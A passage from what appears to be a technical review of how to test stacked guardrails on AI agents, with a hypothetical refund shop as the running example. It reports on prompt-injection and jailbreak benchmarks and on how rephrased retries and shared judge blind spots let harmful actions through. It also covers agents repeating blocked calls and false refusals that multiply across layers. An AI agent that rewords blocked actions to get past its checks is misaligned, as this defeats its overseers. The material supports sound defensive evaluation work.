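Li and colleagues conclude that almost all existing defences are either too weak or too restrictive for deployment. This is convincing for open-ended tasks, but AgentDyn was built entirely from tasks that are hard for defences like CaMeL. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark on which CaMeL does well, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. A shop whose refunds nearly all follow the same steps might lose much less work to such a defence than the AgentDyn results suggest.

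The agent also did much worse on longer tasks. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 100% of two-step tasks but only 23.6% of those that took more than ten steps. Guardrails did not cause the drop, because the agent had no defence in this comparison. Length itself may not have caused it either, because the longer tasks were also more complicated. Testers should compare guarded and unguarded runs on the same tasks, or they may blame a guardrail for failures that would have happened without it.

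The permissions in a test can matter as much as the guardrail's accuracy. In a second experiment, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read records but not to change anything. The success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecoms part of the test, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A refund agent has to change records, so the shop would learn very little from a read-only test about the protection it could have in practice.

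### What the agent does after a block

Agents often get stuck when a guardrail blocks a call without explaining why. *MENTOR* (2026) calls this "stalling" and describes agents that repeat the blocked call, or try other forbidden ones, until they run out of attempts. In one test, AgentSpec blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight.

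Telling an agent why its action was blocked helps, though the effect on task completion is less certain. In the customer-service test by Sankar and colleagues, adding the broken rule and a hint to the refusal cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. The share of blocked actions that agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. A share of 9.1% is not necessarily a poor result, because many of the other blocked actions should never go through. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guardrail, 68.9% with a bare refusal and 70.9% with the explanation, but the two-point gain from the explanation could be due to chance.

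*Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that returns the rule the agent broke and keeps its earlier work, so the agent can correct one call instead of starting again. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that only interrupts the agent. With a GPT-5.1 agent, the guardrail had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of task utility. They suggest that proposing a safer action could reduce the disruption to the task.

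An explanation also has to be right. Choi and colleagues gave warnings from several guardrails to three agent models at the dangerous step of a household task. In one task, the agent is about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it, and the right response is to move the blender first. They compared each agent's next action with the response that people had marked as correct:

| Warning | Agent's next action was correct |
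|---|---|
| Right hazard and right type of risk | 90.4% |
| Right hazard, wrong type of risk | 78.5% |
| Wrong hazard, right type of risk | 58.6% |
| Both wrong | 28.4% |

Guardrail errors did more damage when they concerned the hazard than when they concerned the type of risk. This makes sense, because an agent warned of "electrical risk" still has to work out what to move. But the warnings probably don't explain the whole difference, since a scene that confuses the guardrail may also confuse the agent. Testers could separate these effects by giving the agent a correct and an incorrect warning for the same scene.

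None of the five guardrails named the right hazard in more than 36% of the steps it flagged as risky, so a guardrail can be right to block an action and still misdirect the agent. Because the experiment ended after one action, it is also unclear how many agents would have finished the task safely.

The shop would make the equivalent mistake if it blocked a refund because the payee was wrong but told the agent that the amount was too high. The agent might then send a smaller refund to the same wrong account. The shop should record the reason for each block and check whether the agent's next action fixes the actual problem.

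### Checking only the final reply

Some guardrails intervene just before the user sees the agent's answer. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) tests this arrangement with a guardrail that reads the whole run and releases or blocks the final reply. One check per run takes less compute than a check on every tool call, and most agent software allows a check at this point. But like any output guardrail, this one cannot undo actions the agent has already taken.

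For this reason, the test covers only cases in which blocking the reply is supposed to prevent the harm. These are the numbers of unsafe replies that reached the user, with the larger of the two AgentDoG 1.5 models tested:

| Test set | What counts as unsafe | No guardrail | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | The reply indicates that a harmful financial action is complete | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
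| AgentHazard, one category | The reply leaks hidden instructions or system details | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench, selected cases | The reply reveals private or dangerous content | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

The AgentHazard result is the best evidence that reading the whole run helps, because Llama Guard stopped nothing there. The other two sets are too small to rank the guardrails. With 3 unsafe replies in 16, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 43%.

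The ClawSafety measure has a more basic problem. If the agent really has made a harmful payment, blocking its report of the payment does not reduce the loss and could make matters worse by keeping the user from finding out. Testers should check the payment records in these cases and count the harm as completed if the money has moved.

The comparison also includes no false alarm rate for harmless replies. AgentDoG 1.5 produces its first word in less than a second on average, but it writes an analysis before giving its verdict. At the reported speed and length, the larger model would take about 8 to 11 seconds to finish. The shop allows its guardrails to add one second, so this guardrail would be too slow unless it could reach a verdict much sooner.

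For the shop, a final check makes sense as protection against leaks, alongside an action guardrail that checks refunds before the software pays them.

### When the test setup gives a false result

An agent can look safe because it is not capable enough to carry out the attack. In *AgentDyn*, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 11.9% of the time against both Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, but Claude completed 60% of the tasks without an attack and Llama completed 10%. Llama's low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that it can resist planted instructions, and the rate will probably rise if its abilities improve.

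A weak agent can also hide the value of a guardrail. Sankar and colleagues used the same rules with models of different sizes. For the smallest model, the guardrail cut the success rate of instructions planted in outside content from 3.1% to 1.7%. For a model with 9 billion parameters, it cut the rate from 37.0% to 4.9%. Testers can check whether an agent is too weak by asking it directly to perform the attacker's task, in a safe copy of the environment with the guardrails off. If the agent fails even then, its failure to carry out the task during an attack is little evidence of security.

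The opposite problem arises when the agent resists the attack without help. Li and colleagues found that, without defences, their standard attack succeeded only 0.4% of the time against GPT-5-mini and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A guardrail can barely improve on such rates, so testers need stronger attacks. Older agents such as GPT-4o leave more room for improvement, but a guardrail's benefit for them may not carry over to the agent a company uses.

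Retry rules can also change the result. In the *OSGuard* test, the agent could revise a blocked action twice before the run ended. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a system that permanently blocks the call and alerts a person once the agent reaches an adjustable retry limit. In *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), the test software allowed one revision, but that rule was not part of the guardrail under test. Testers should use the live product's retry rule and record it as part of the system.

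Retries give an agent extra chances to cause harm, as they do for an attacker. If a guardrail misses 10% of improper refunds at random, an agent with three tries will succeed about 27% of the time, but a test that ends a run at the first block will measure only 10%. A fixed rule will keep blocking an identical call, but a language-model judge may accept the same refund if the agent explains it differently. The shop should let test runs continue after a block as they would in the live product, and count harm on any try.

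Simulated tools can hide problems that real ones would cause. For example, a real payment service can time out after sending the money, and an agent that tries again will then pay twice. A simulated service might miss this problem because it always reports success or failure at once. Sankar and colleagues guard against double payment by recording a single-use action before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat it while the outcome is unknown. To test this protection, the shop's test environment should include time-outs, duplicate messages and delayed updates.

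Simulated people cause similar problems. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to stand in for the screen where a customer confirms an action, and their audit found that the model had generated some confirmations incorrectly. If a simulated customer approves a change that the real customer would have refused, the guardrail will let it through, and the payment records may not show the mistake. Li and colleagues told their agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because many runs otherwise stopped halfway, but this also removed a safeguard that a real shop might rely on.

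The simulator may leave out evidence that a guardrail needs. Choi and colleagues found that a microwave looked much the same in their simulator whether it was on or off, so they edited the images to add a glow. Without that edit, a guardrail might have had no way to detect the danger. Before counting a miss against a guardrail, testers should check that a person with the same information could have made the right decision.

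## Measuring whether layers miss the same cases

The refund shop's guardrails may together miss at most 2% of cases involving the kinds of harm their builders planned for. No single guardrail has to be that accurate, because a fraud succeeds only if every layer in its path lets it through. But a second layer helps only if it catches cases the first one misses.

### Why miss rates may not multiply

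People usually justify stacking defences by multiplying the layers' miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that an attack's chance of success is the product of these rates if the layers fail independently.

The protection from stacking defences depends greatly on whether they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail together, they all fail once in ten times, and the other nine add no protection beyond the first.

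Real layers usually fall somewhere in between. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

**joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

The error correlation, φ, is zero if the two layers' misses are unrelated, positive if the layers tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) explains that the formula is exact when both layers judge the same inputs. Testers can therefore count the joint misses and solve for φ.

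| φ | Joint miss rate if each layer misses 10% | Joint miss rate if each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A small correlation increases the combined miss rate by a larger factor when each layer misses few cases. At φ = 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% let through about twice as many cases as multiplying their miss rates predicts, while two layers that each miss 1% let through eleven times as many. Even in the 1% example, the second layer still stops about nine tenths of what gets past the first. Positive correlation reduces the value of stacking but doesn't eliminate it, as Alotaibi and Ahmed also note.

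A low φ can be misleading when the layers' miss rates are very different. If one layer misses 86% of cases and another misses 10%, φ cannot be higher than about 0.14, even if the weak layer catches nothing that the strong one misses. Testers should always report the joint miss rate and each layer's own miss rate alongside φ.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem earlier with critical software. One proposal for making it safer was to have several teams write the same program and take a majority vote of the outputs. The predicted gain depended on the programs failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

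Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

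If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. Some of the mistakes were easy to understand. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

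Supporters of the voting method disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper rejected independence of failures only for this one program. It warned that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but did not call it useless. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports that majority votes of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some trios were still less reliable than some single versions.

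*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and found the same pattern. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Taking the majority vote of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A guardrail's policy is its specification, so a vague rule about "recorded faults" could cause every layer of the refund shop's stack to make the same mistake.

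Shared mistakes do not require any contact between the builders. In a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, some inputs are simply harder than others, and this alone makes separately built programs fail together. The same reasoning applies to guardrails. In this invented example, all three layers miss 10% of frauds overall, and their misses are independent within each kind of fraud:

| Kind of fraud | Share of cases | Layer A misses | Layer B misses | Layer C misses |
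|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Disguised | 20% | 42% | 42% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Multiplying the miss rates of any two of these layers gives a predicted joint miss rate of 1%. But A and B are both weak on disguised frauds, so together they miss 3.6%. A and C have opposite weaknesses, so together they miss less than 0.4%.

The second result is an example of what Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Teams that use different methods may find different inputs difficult, so in theory their programs can do even better together than programs that fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn that nobody could justify assuming this in a real project. A layer can also be too weak to help, however different it is. Still, the model gives a good reason to combine guardrails that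 work in different ways, and a recent study of agent guardrails tested this idea.

### Rules and judges checking an agent's actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) measured how often different guardrails miss the same harmful actions by AI agents. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, such as commands that delete data or expose passwords. Of these, 560 were labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Yang measured misses on the "block" actions and false alarms on the "allow" actions.

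One guardrail was a set of 174 rules from AgentTrust, Yang's own software for checking agents' tool calls, that match patterns in the text of an action. The other four were language-model judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, a Haiku, a Sonnet and an Opus. Every guardrail judged every action, so their verdicts can be compared case by case. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions for harmful actions contained a word that gave away the answer. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the guardrails.

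These are the results for two pairs:

| Pair | Misses alone | Joint misses predicted by multiplication | Actual joint misses | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 75 (13.4%) and 59 (10.5%) | 7.9 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) | −0.02 |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 (10.5%) and 59 (10.5%) | 6.2 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) | 0.43 |

The rules are less accurate than Haiku, but they work much better alongside Opus. Of the 75 harmful actions that the rules missed, Opus also missed 7, or 9%, which is about its usual miss rate. Of the 59 that Haiku missed, Opus also missed 29, or 49%.

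The association between misses was statistically significant in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs that combined rules with a judge.

### Converting joint misses into a number of layers

Yang also turns each result into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". Suppose a stack had n independent layers that each missed a share g of harmful cases. Together they would miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the joint miss rate that testers actually observe, and solving for n, gives:

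**n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)**

For g, Yang uses the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which is √(p₁p₂) for two layers. Two layers then score exactly 2 if the rate at which both miss the same case is p₁p₂.

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119. The joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125, so n is −4.38 ÷ −2.13, or 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.0518, so n is −2.96 ÷ −2.25, or 1.32. Adding Opus to Haiku is therefore worth about a third of an independent layer.

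The 2.06 is less precise than it looks because it depends on only seven joint misses. Its 95% interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48, which corresponds to a joint miss rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%. The interval for Haiku and Opus is 1.16 to 1.49, so the difference between the two pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

The measure can also mislead when two layers have different miss rates. Layers that overlap as much as possible score 1 if their miss rates are equal, but higher if the rates differ. Yang tested a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the harmful actions. Paired with a judge, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97, which makes the two look nearly independent. But their miss rates were so far apart that even with as much overlap as possible, they would have scored at least 1.83. Yang therefore reports this minimum next to every score.

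In the main test, pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57, while the rules paired with one judge scored between 1.80 and 2.13. Using judges from different companies did not help much. Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.43. The four original judges together were equivalent to fewer than two independent layers.

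Kohli (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The adjustment that testers use for variants of the same goal gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The models judged sentences rather than harmful actions, and the number of independent votes describes majority voting rather than joint misses. Still, the similarity between the two studies makes it much less likely that Yang's result is peculiar to one set of actions.

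### When a guardrail asks for human review

A verdict of "review" sends an action to a person, and testers have to decide whether that counts as a catch. The actions in Yang's test never reached a person, so there was no way to know how many a reviewer would have stopped. Yang therefore scored everything twice, counting "review" as a catch in the lenient count and as a miss in the strict count. The figures for the two pairs above use the lenient count.

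The choice mattered most for GPT-5.5, which asked for review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. The other layers did so between 2 and 17 times. Yang lists five conclusions that changed:

| Question | Lenient count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| How often does GPT-5.5 miss? | 1.4%, far better than any other judge | 9.8%, only slightly better than Opus (10.9%) |
| How closely do its misses match those of other judges? | φ from 0.15 to 0.25 | φ of at least 0.33, in line with the other pairs |
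| Do stacks with the rules beat stacks of two judges? | In 6 of 12 comparisons | In 12 of 12 |
| How many misses does it catch when added to the three Claude judges? | 21 | 13 |
| What are its pairs with the Claude judges worth? | 1.40 to 1.57 layers | 1.34 to 1.44 layers |

Only the first three of these five changes are reversals, though Yang calls them all that. In the last two, GPT-5.5's advantage shrinks but does not disappear. More importantly, in all five the lenient count favoured the judge that sent actions to review most often. Under that count, a guardrail that sent every action to review would never miss anything, even if nobody reviewed any of them.

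A company with real reviewers can estimate the miss rate more accurately than either count does by measuring how often its reviewers approve harmful actions. GPT-5.5 let 8 harmful actions through and referred 47 to review. If reviewers wrongly approved a quarter of those 47, about 20 harmful actions would go ahead in total, a miss rate of 3.5%. Testers should measure reviewers' error rate under a realistic workload, since people rushing through a long queue probably miss more.

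Referring acceptable actions also counts against a guardrail. The refund shop includes held conversations in its 1% false alarm budget, so a guardrail cannot score well there by referring every uncertain case.

### What a new layer adds

Companies usually compare guardrails by testing each one alone. Yang shows that this can be a poor way to choose the next layer of a stack. With the strict count, the three Claude judges all missed the same 32 harmful actions. The table shows what happens when one more layer joins them:

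| Added layer | Its miss rate alone | Of the 32 joint misses, it catches | Joint misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 | 19 |
| Rules | 13.9% | 28 | 4 |
| Rules with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 28 | 4 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 30 |

GPT-5.5 is the most accurate of these layers tested alone, but it catches fewer than half as many of the 32 as the rules do. The layer that performs worst alone is not necessarily the best one to add, however. The blocklist, like the rules, works differently from the judges, but it catches so little that it adds almost nothing.

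The cloud pack, an extra set of rules for cloud computing, is an even clearer example. It caught none of the actions that every judge in the stack had missed, whichever three of the four judges were used. It did cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%, and a buyer who saw only those numbers would probably install it. But nearly all of that improvement came on the set of cloud-related actions, where all four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly caught.

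The pack might be useful to a company that runs the rules alone or wants to save money by calling a judge less often. Yang cautions against assuming that new rules always duplicate what judges catch, because the result comes from one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught cases. But one counterexample is enough to show that a layer's own miss rate does not reliably predict what it will add.

Testers should not choose layers by the number of equivalent layers alone. On the cloud-related actions, adding the pack lowered that number for the rules and GPT-5.5 from 1.96 to 1.71 under the strict count, although the stack missed exactly the same actions as before. The pack improved the rules only where GPT-5.5 was already right, so GPT-5.5 also missed a larger share of the actions that the rules still missed.

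Unlike misses, false alarms are better when the layers make them on the same cases, because any layer can block an acceptable action. The rules and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 acceptable actions, and 6 of these were the same. Together they wrongly flagged 28, or 11.4%, compared with about 33 if their errors had been independent. Yang rightly avoids drawing a general conclusion from six cases, but testers should count combined false alarms as well as joint misses.

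### When another model answers

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges and sent it the actions in 112 batches, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of those batches. Only 12 of the 50 answers came after a visible refusal, and in 36 cases the transcript didn't show that the model had changed. Yang noticed those 36 only because the test recorded which model answered each call.

The switches were also unevenly spread. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud-related set but only 32% in another set, so a comparison of Opus's results on the two sets would partly have been a comparison of two different models.

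Yang had planned to use only the answers from the more common version. That would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all the answers and also reported the two versions separately. Abandoning a plan after seeing the data is a reason for suspicion, but it seems to have done little harm here, because the correlation between Opus's misses and the rules' misses was close to zero for both versions.

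To check the result further, Yang ran the three Claude judges again and confirmed the version on every call. The judges' individual scores changed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 acceptable ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 had missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4 in the main test. Yet the overlap between layers hardly changed. Under the strict count, pairs of judges scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and the rules with one judge scored between 1.88 and 2.18. This is the best evidence in the study that the difference between the two kinds of pair is real.

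### How far the result goes

The miss rates for the rules and Opus multiply almost perfectly when three sets of actions are combined, but the mix of sets may make this result look better than it should. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of two sets. Yang had tuned the rules on one of these and added rules after seeing failures in the other. In the cloud-related set, which the rules were not designed for, they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. That set contained less than a sixth of all the harmful actions but accounted for more than half of the rules' misses.

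When Yang compared the layers within each set, the estimated association between the rules and Opus rose. The odds that Opus would miss an action were about twice as high if the rules had missed it too. The same was true, to varying degrees, for each of the other judges. None of these associations was statistically significant, but they are a good reason not to assume that rules and judges are independent.

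Yang did not establish independence either. The plan was to claim it only if the data could rule out odds more than twice as high or less than half as high. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed, and three had too few cases to pass even if the layers really were independent. A looser test could not establish independence, because a pair of judges whose misses clearly overlapped passed it too.

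A set of risky commands from another research team gave a weaker result. The rules missed 431 of the 558 commands, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. The misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Pairs of judges still overlapped more, as in Yang's main test, but the shop can't assume the rules in its own stack will do as well as they did in that test.

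It is also unclear why the judges miss the same actions. Some actions may be hard for any guardrail to recognise, or the judges may share a weakness because language models learn from similar text and process it in similar ways. A new kind of guardrail can fix a shared weakness, but it may do no better on actions that are hard for any guardrail.

To separate these explanations, Yang estimated each action's difficulty from how many of the other layers missed it, then compared actions of similar difficulty. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on which layers were used to measure it and how Yang counted reviews. A better measure of difficulty might explain more of the remainder, so the remainder is not necessarily a shared weakness. Yang also checked whether disguised commands led the judges to miss the same cases. The judges jointly missed disguised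 commands less often than plain ones, but there were too few cases to rule this explanation out.

Finally, the actions were fixed in advance, so attacks on the assembled stack need a separate test. Someone who knew the rules could write a harmful command that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to stop it.

### Measuring the overlap in the shop's own stack

The shop can run the same kind of test on its input and action guardrails. It needs to switch off blocking and record both verdicts on every case. Otherwise, requests that the input guardrail stopped would never reach the action guardrail, and the shop could not tell which of them the action guardrail would have caught.

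Both guardrails also have to judge the same attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work described defences as failing on the same inputs, although each defence had faced a different prompt, tuned against it. Such a test can show that the same harmful goals are achievable against both defences, but not that one prompt gets past both. Yang cites the correlations in that earlier version as similar to those between the judges, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it seems.

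Here are invented results for 1,280 improper refund requests:

| | Action guardrail blocks | Action guardrail misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail blocks | 1,102 | 50 |
| Input guardrail misses | 102 | 26 |

The input guardrail misses 128 requests (10%) and the action guardrail misses 76 (5.9%). Multiplying these rates predicts a joint miss rate of 0.6%, below the shop's 2% limit. But the two guardrails miss 26 of the same requests, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.4% to 3.0%), so the stack fails to meet the limit. The error correlation is only 0.20, but it makes the joint miss rate more than three times the predicted rate.

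The shop should then read the 26 requests. Suppose 19 of them split a large refund into several small ones. The shop could retrain either guardrail, but a few lines of ordinary code that add up each account's recent refunds would probably be cheaper and would not depend on how a customer words a request. If the code caught all 19, 7 joint misses would remain, or 0.5%. The shop would still have to confirm this on new cases, because it designed the check after reading these.

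## Testing the whole stack in each configuration

The refund shop can count how many of a fixed set of requests get past both its input and action guardrails, but that count doesn't capture everything that happens in its live system. The guardrails run in order, so an early one can change what a later one reads or stop it from running. The agent may try again after a block. An attacker can also look for requests that get past every guardrail.

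Even a correct block can make the overall result worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) placed guardrails in front of language models that received high-risk medical questions. The guardrails blocked some questions before the model could give a more helpful refusal, so users got a standard message instead. A test of the guardrail alone would count each of these blocks as a success.

### Three questions about a stack

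Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker reach the same harmful goals past each layer? | Attack each layer separately, with prompts tuned against it, and compare the goals reached. |
| Do the layers miss the same input? | Give every layer the same prompts and compare the misses. |
| What gets past the assembled stack? | Attack the complete system. |

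The first test can record a goal as having beaten two layers even if no single prompt gets past both. The second test avoids this mistake but covers only the prompts testers happened to collect. Only the third measures the system a company deploys.

In their August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all three tests on seven safeguards. Five were guardrails: a filter for improbable text, a simpler check for unusual text, two probes and a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters. The other two changed how the model produced its answer. One added instructions encouraging it to refuse, and the other ran several altered copies of the prompt and took a majority vote. The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They used an automated attack to pursue 100 harmful goals and repeated it three times for each safeguard.

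### Repeating the attack with no safeguards

In the first test, the error correlation (φ) between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, leaving out pairs with the guard classifier. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on the model with no safeguards, and the average correlation between runs was 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards were above that, and by less than 0.03, which is well within chance. The correlations therefore don't by themselves show that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

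The unprotected runs agree because some harmful goals are easier to reach than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the association between the safeguards. Five of the six safeguards in these pairs also did very little against this attack, which succeeded between 72% and 75% of the time against them and 74% of the time with no safeguards. Comparing two of those five was therefore almost the same as comparing two attacks on the unprotected model.

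The second test confirmed that some layers did little. On 800 shared prompts, the improbable-text filter and one of the probes blocked nothing, so their correlation was 1. The guard classifier blocked 786. Testers should always score the unprotected model on the same prompts, because otherwise two layers that do nothing will look like working layers that share every weakness.

The refund shop can use the same control. If its adaptive attacker reaches 12 goals in one run and 17 in another against an unchanged stack, a rise from 12 to 16 after the shop removes a layer means very little. Two runs may not be enough to judge how much results vary between runs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their study on a second model, Llama-2-7B, the first two unprotected runs had a correlation of 0.50, but adding a third lowered the average correlation to 0.30.

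### What got past the assembled stack

For the third question, Alotaibi and Ahmed first predicted each stack's attack success rate from the separate tests, by counting the goals that the attack had reached against every safeguard in it. Then they attacked the assembled stack:

| Stack | Best single safeguard | Predicted for the stack | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
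| Six, without the guard classifier | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Improbable-text filter and unusual-text check | 72% | 65% | 72% |

The six-layer stack let through 57.3%, ten percentage points more than predicted. Multiplying the six layers' separate rates would have given a far worse prediction, about 14%. The full stack's results are too close together to compare, because the guard classifier stopped nearly everything by itself. None of Alotaibi and Ahmed's four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

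The researchers attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers, but much of it may come from chance differences between attack runs. Two runs on the unprotected model, each with 74% success and a correlation of 0.62, would both reach the same goal only about 67% of the time. The prediction method would therefore predict 67% success against two layers that do nothing, when the true figure is 74%. This seven-point gap is about as large as those for the real pairs. The problem is worse with six layers, because the method counts a goal only if six separate searches all reach it.

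Either way, testers can't calculate a stack's attack success rate from attacks on its parts. They have to attack the stack.

### False refusals across the stack

The evidence that safeguards interact is much stronger for harmless requests, because testing them involves no search whose outcome could depend on luck. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts on topics similar to the harmful ones. When they tested the seven safeguards separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. It also refused 398 of 400 prompts from another collection of harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

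These extra refusals probably come from the two safeguards that change how the model answers. Instructions that encourage refusal may not make the model refuse a prompt on their own, but they may do so once another safeguard has also altered the text. A stack whose layers only check the same case and block or allow it can't produce extra refusals, since it refuses only what at least one layer refuses. The shop should expect similar surprises if a layer edits an attachment, switches to another model or sends the agent back to try again.

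Used alone, the guard classifier let 3.0% of attacks succeed and refused 26 of the 100 harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards more than tripled the refusals without measurably improving security. The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so the false refusal rate would be lower in ordinary traffic, but a company that looked only at attack success would have no reason to notice the extra refusals.

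### A different attack changes the ranking

The guard classifier looked far less effective against a second attack, in which a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. This attack succeeded against the classifier 19.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the first attack, even though it used only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The classifier barely helped, since the second attack succeeded only 22% of the time against the unprotected model. The instructions encouraging refusal, which had no visible effect on the first attack, cut the second attack's success rate to 7%.

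Anyone choosing a single safeguard would have picked the guard classifier after the first test and the added instructions after the second. The same problem affects whole stacks. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that standard attacks can make a layered pipeline look more secure than it is.

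### How far small, old models limit the result

None of these percentages is a good estimate for a current product. Vicuna refuses far less readily than a current commercial model, and the study covered only single-message jailbreaks, not agents or planted instructions.

Llama-2, which is equally old and small but refuses more readily, provided a partial check. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded 14.7% of the time. With the six-layer stack it succeeded 6.3% of the time, which was again worse than predicted (1.3%) and no better than with the stack's best single safeguard (5.3%). The seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attempts. Llama-2 refused half of the harmless prompts without safeguards and all of them with the full stack, so the test could not show whether the layers interacted to affect false refusals.

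A safeguard can also work on one model and not another. In a test that used the same prompts on both models, taking a majority vote over altered copies of each prompt cut attack success from 76% to 54% on Vicuna. On Llama-2, attack success went from 15% to 17%.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *NRT-Bench*, attacking a team of five AI agents running a simulated nuclear control room. Turning on all ten optional guardrail layers lowered attack success from 27.1% to 20.2% when the agents used GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it from 36.4% to 38.5% when they used Claude Haiku 4.5. The rise could easily be due to chance.

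The contrast was larger when the team included a safety adviser and the plant started in normal conditions. In that setup, the layers cut attack success from 18.1% to 1.4% for GPT but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude. Each figure comes from only 72 sessions, and Lee and colleagues caution that the largest differences need repeating. The adviser also used the same model as the rest of the team, so changing the model changed one of the defences too. Still, the results are another reason to repeat the live test after changing the agent model.

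### What it means to remove a layer

Testers often measure a layer's contribution by switching it off and counting the extra misses. The answer depends on what happens to the cases that the layer would have checked. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, tested this on a gateway from their own research group that checks for prompt injection around an agent's tools. Earlier layers handle the clear cases and send uncertain ones to a classifier. On a set of 25,000 prompts, 7,453 reached the classifier, and there were three reasonable ways to switch it off:

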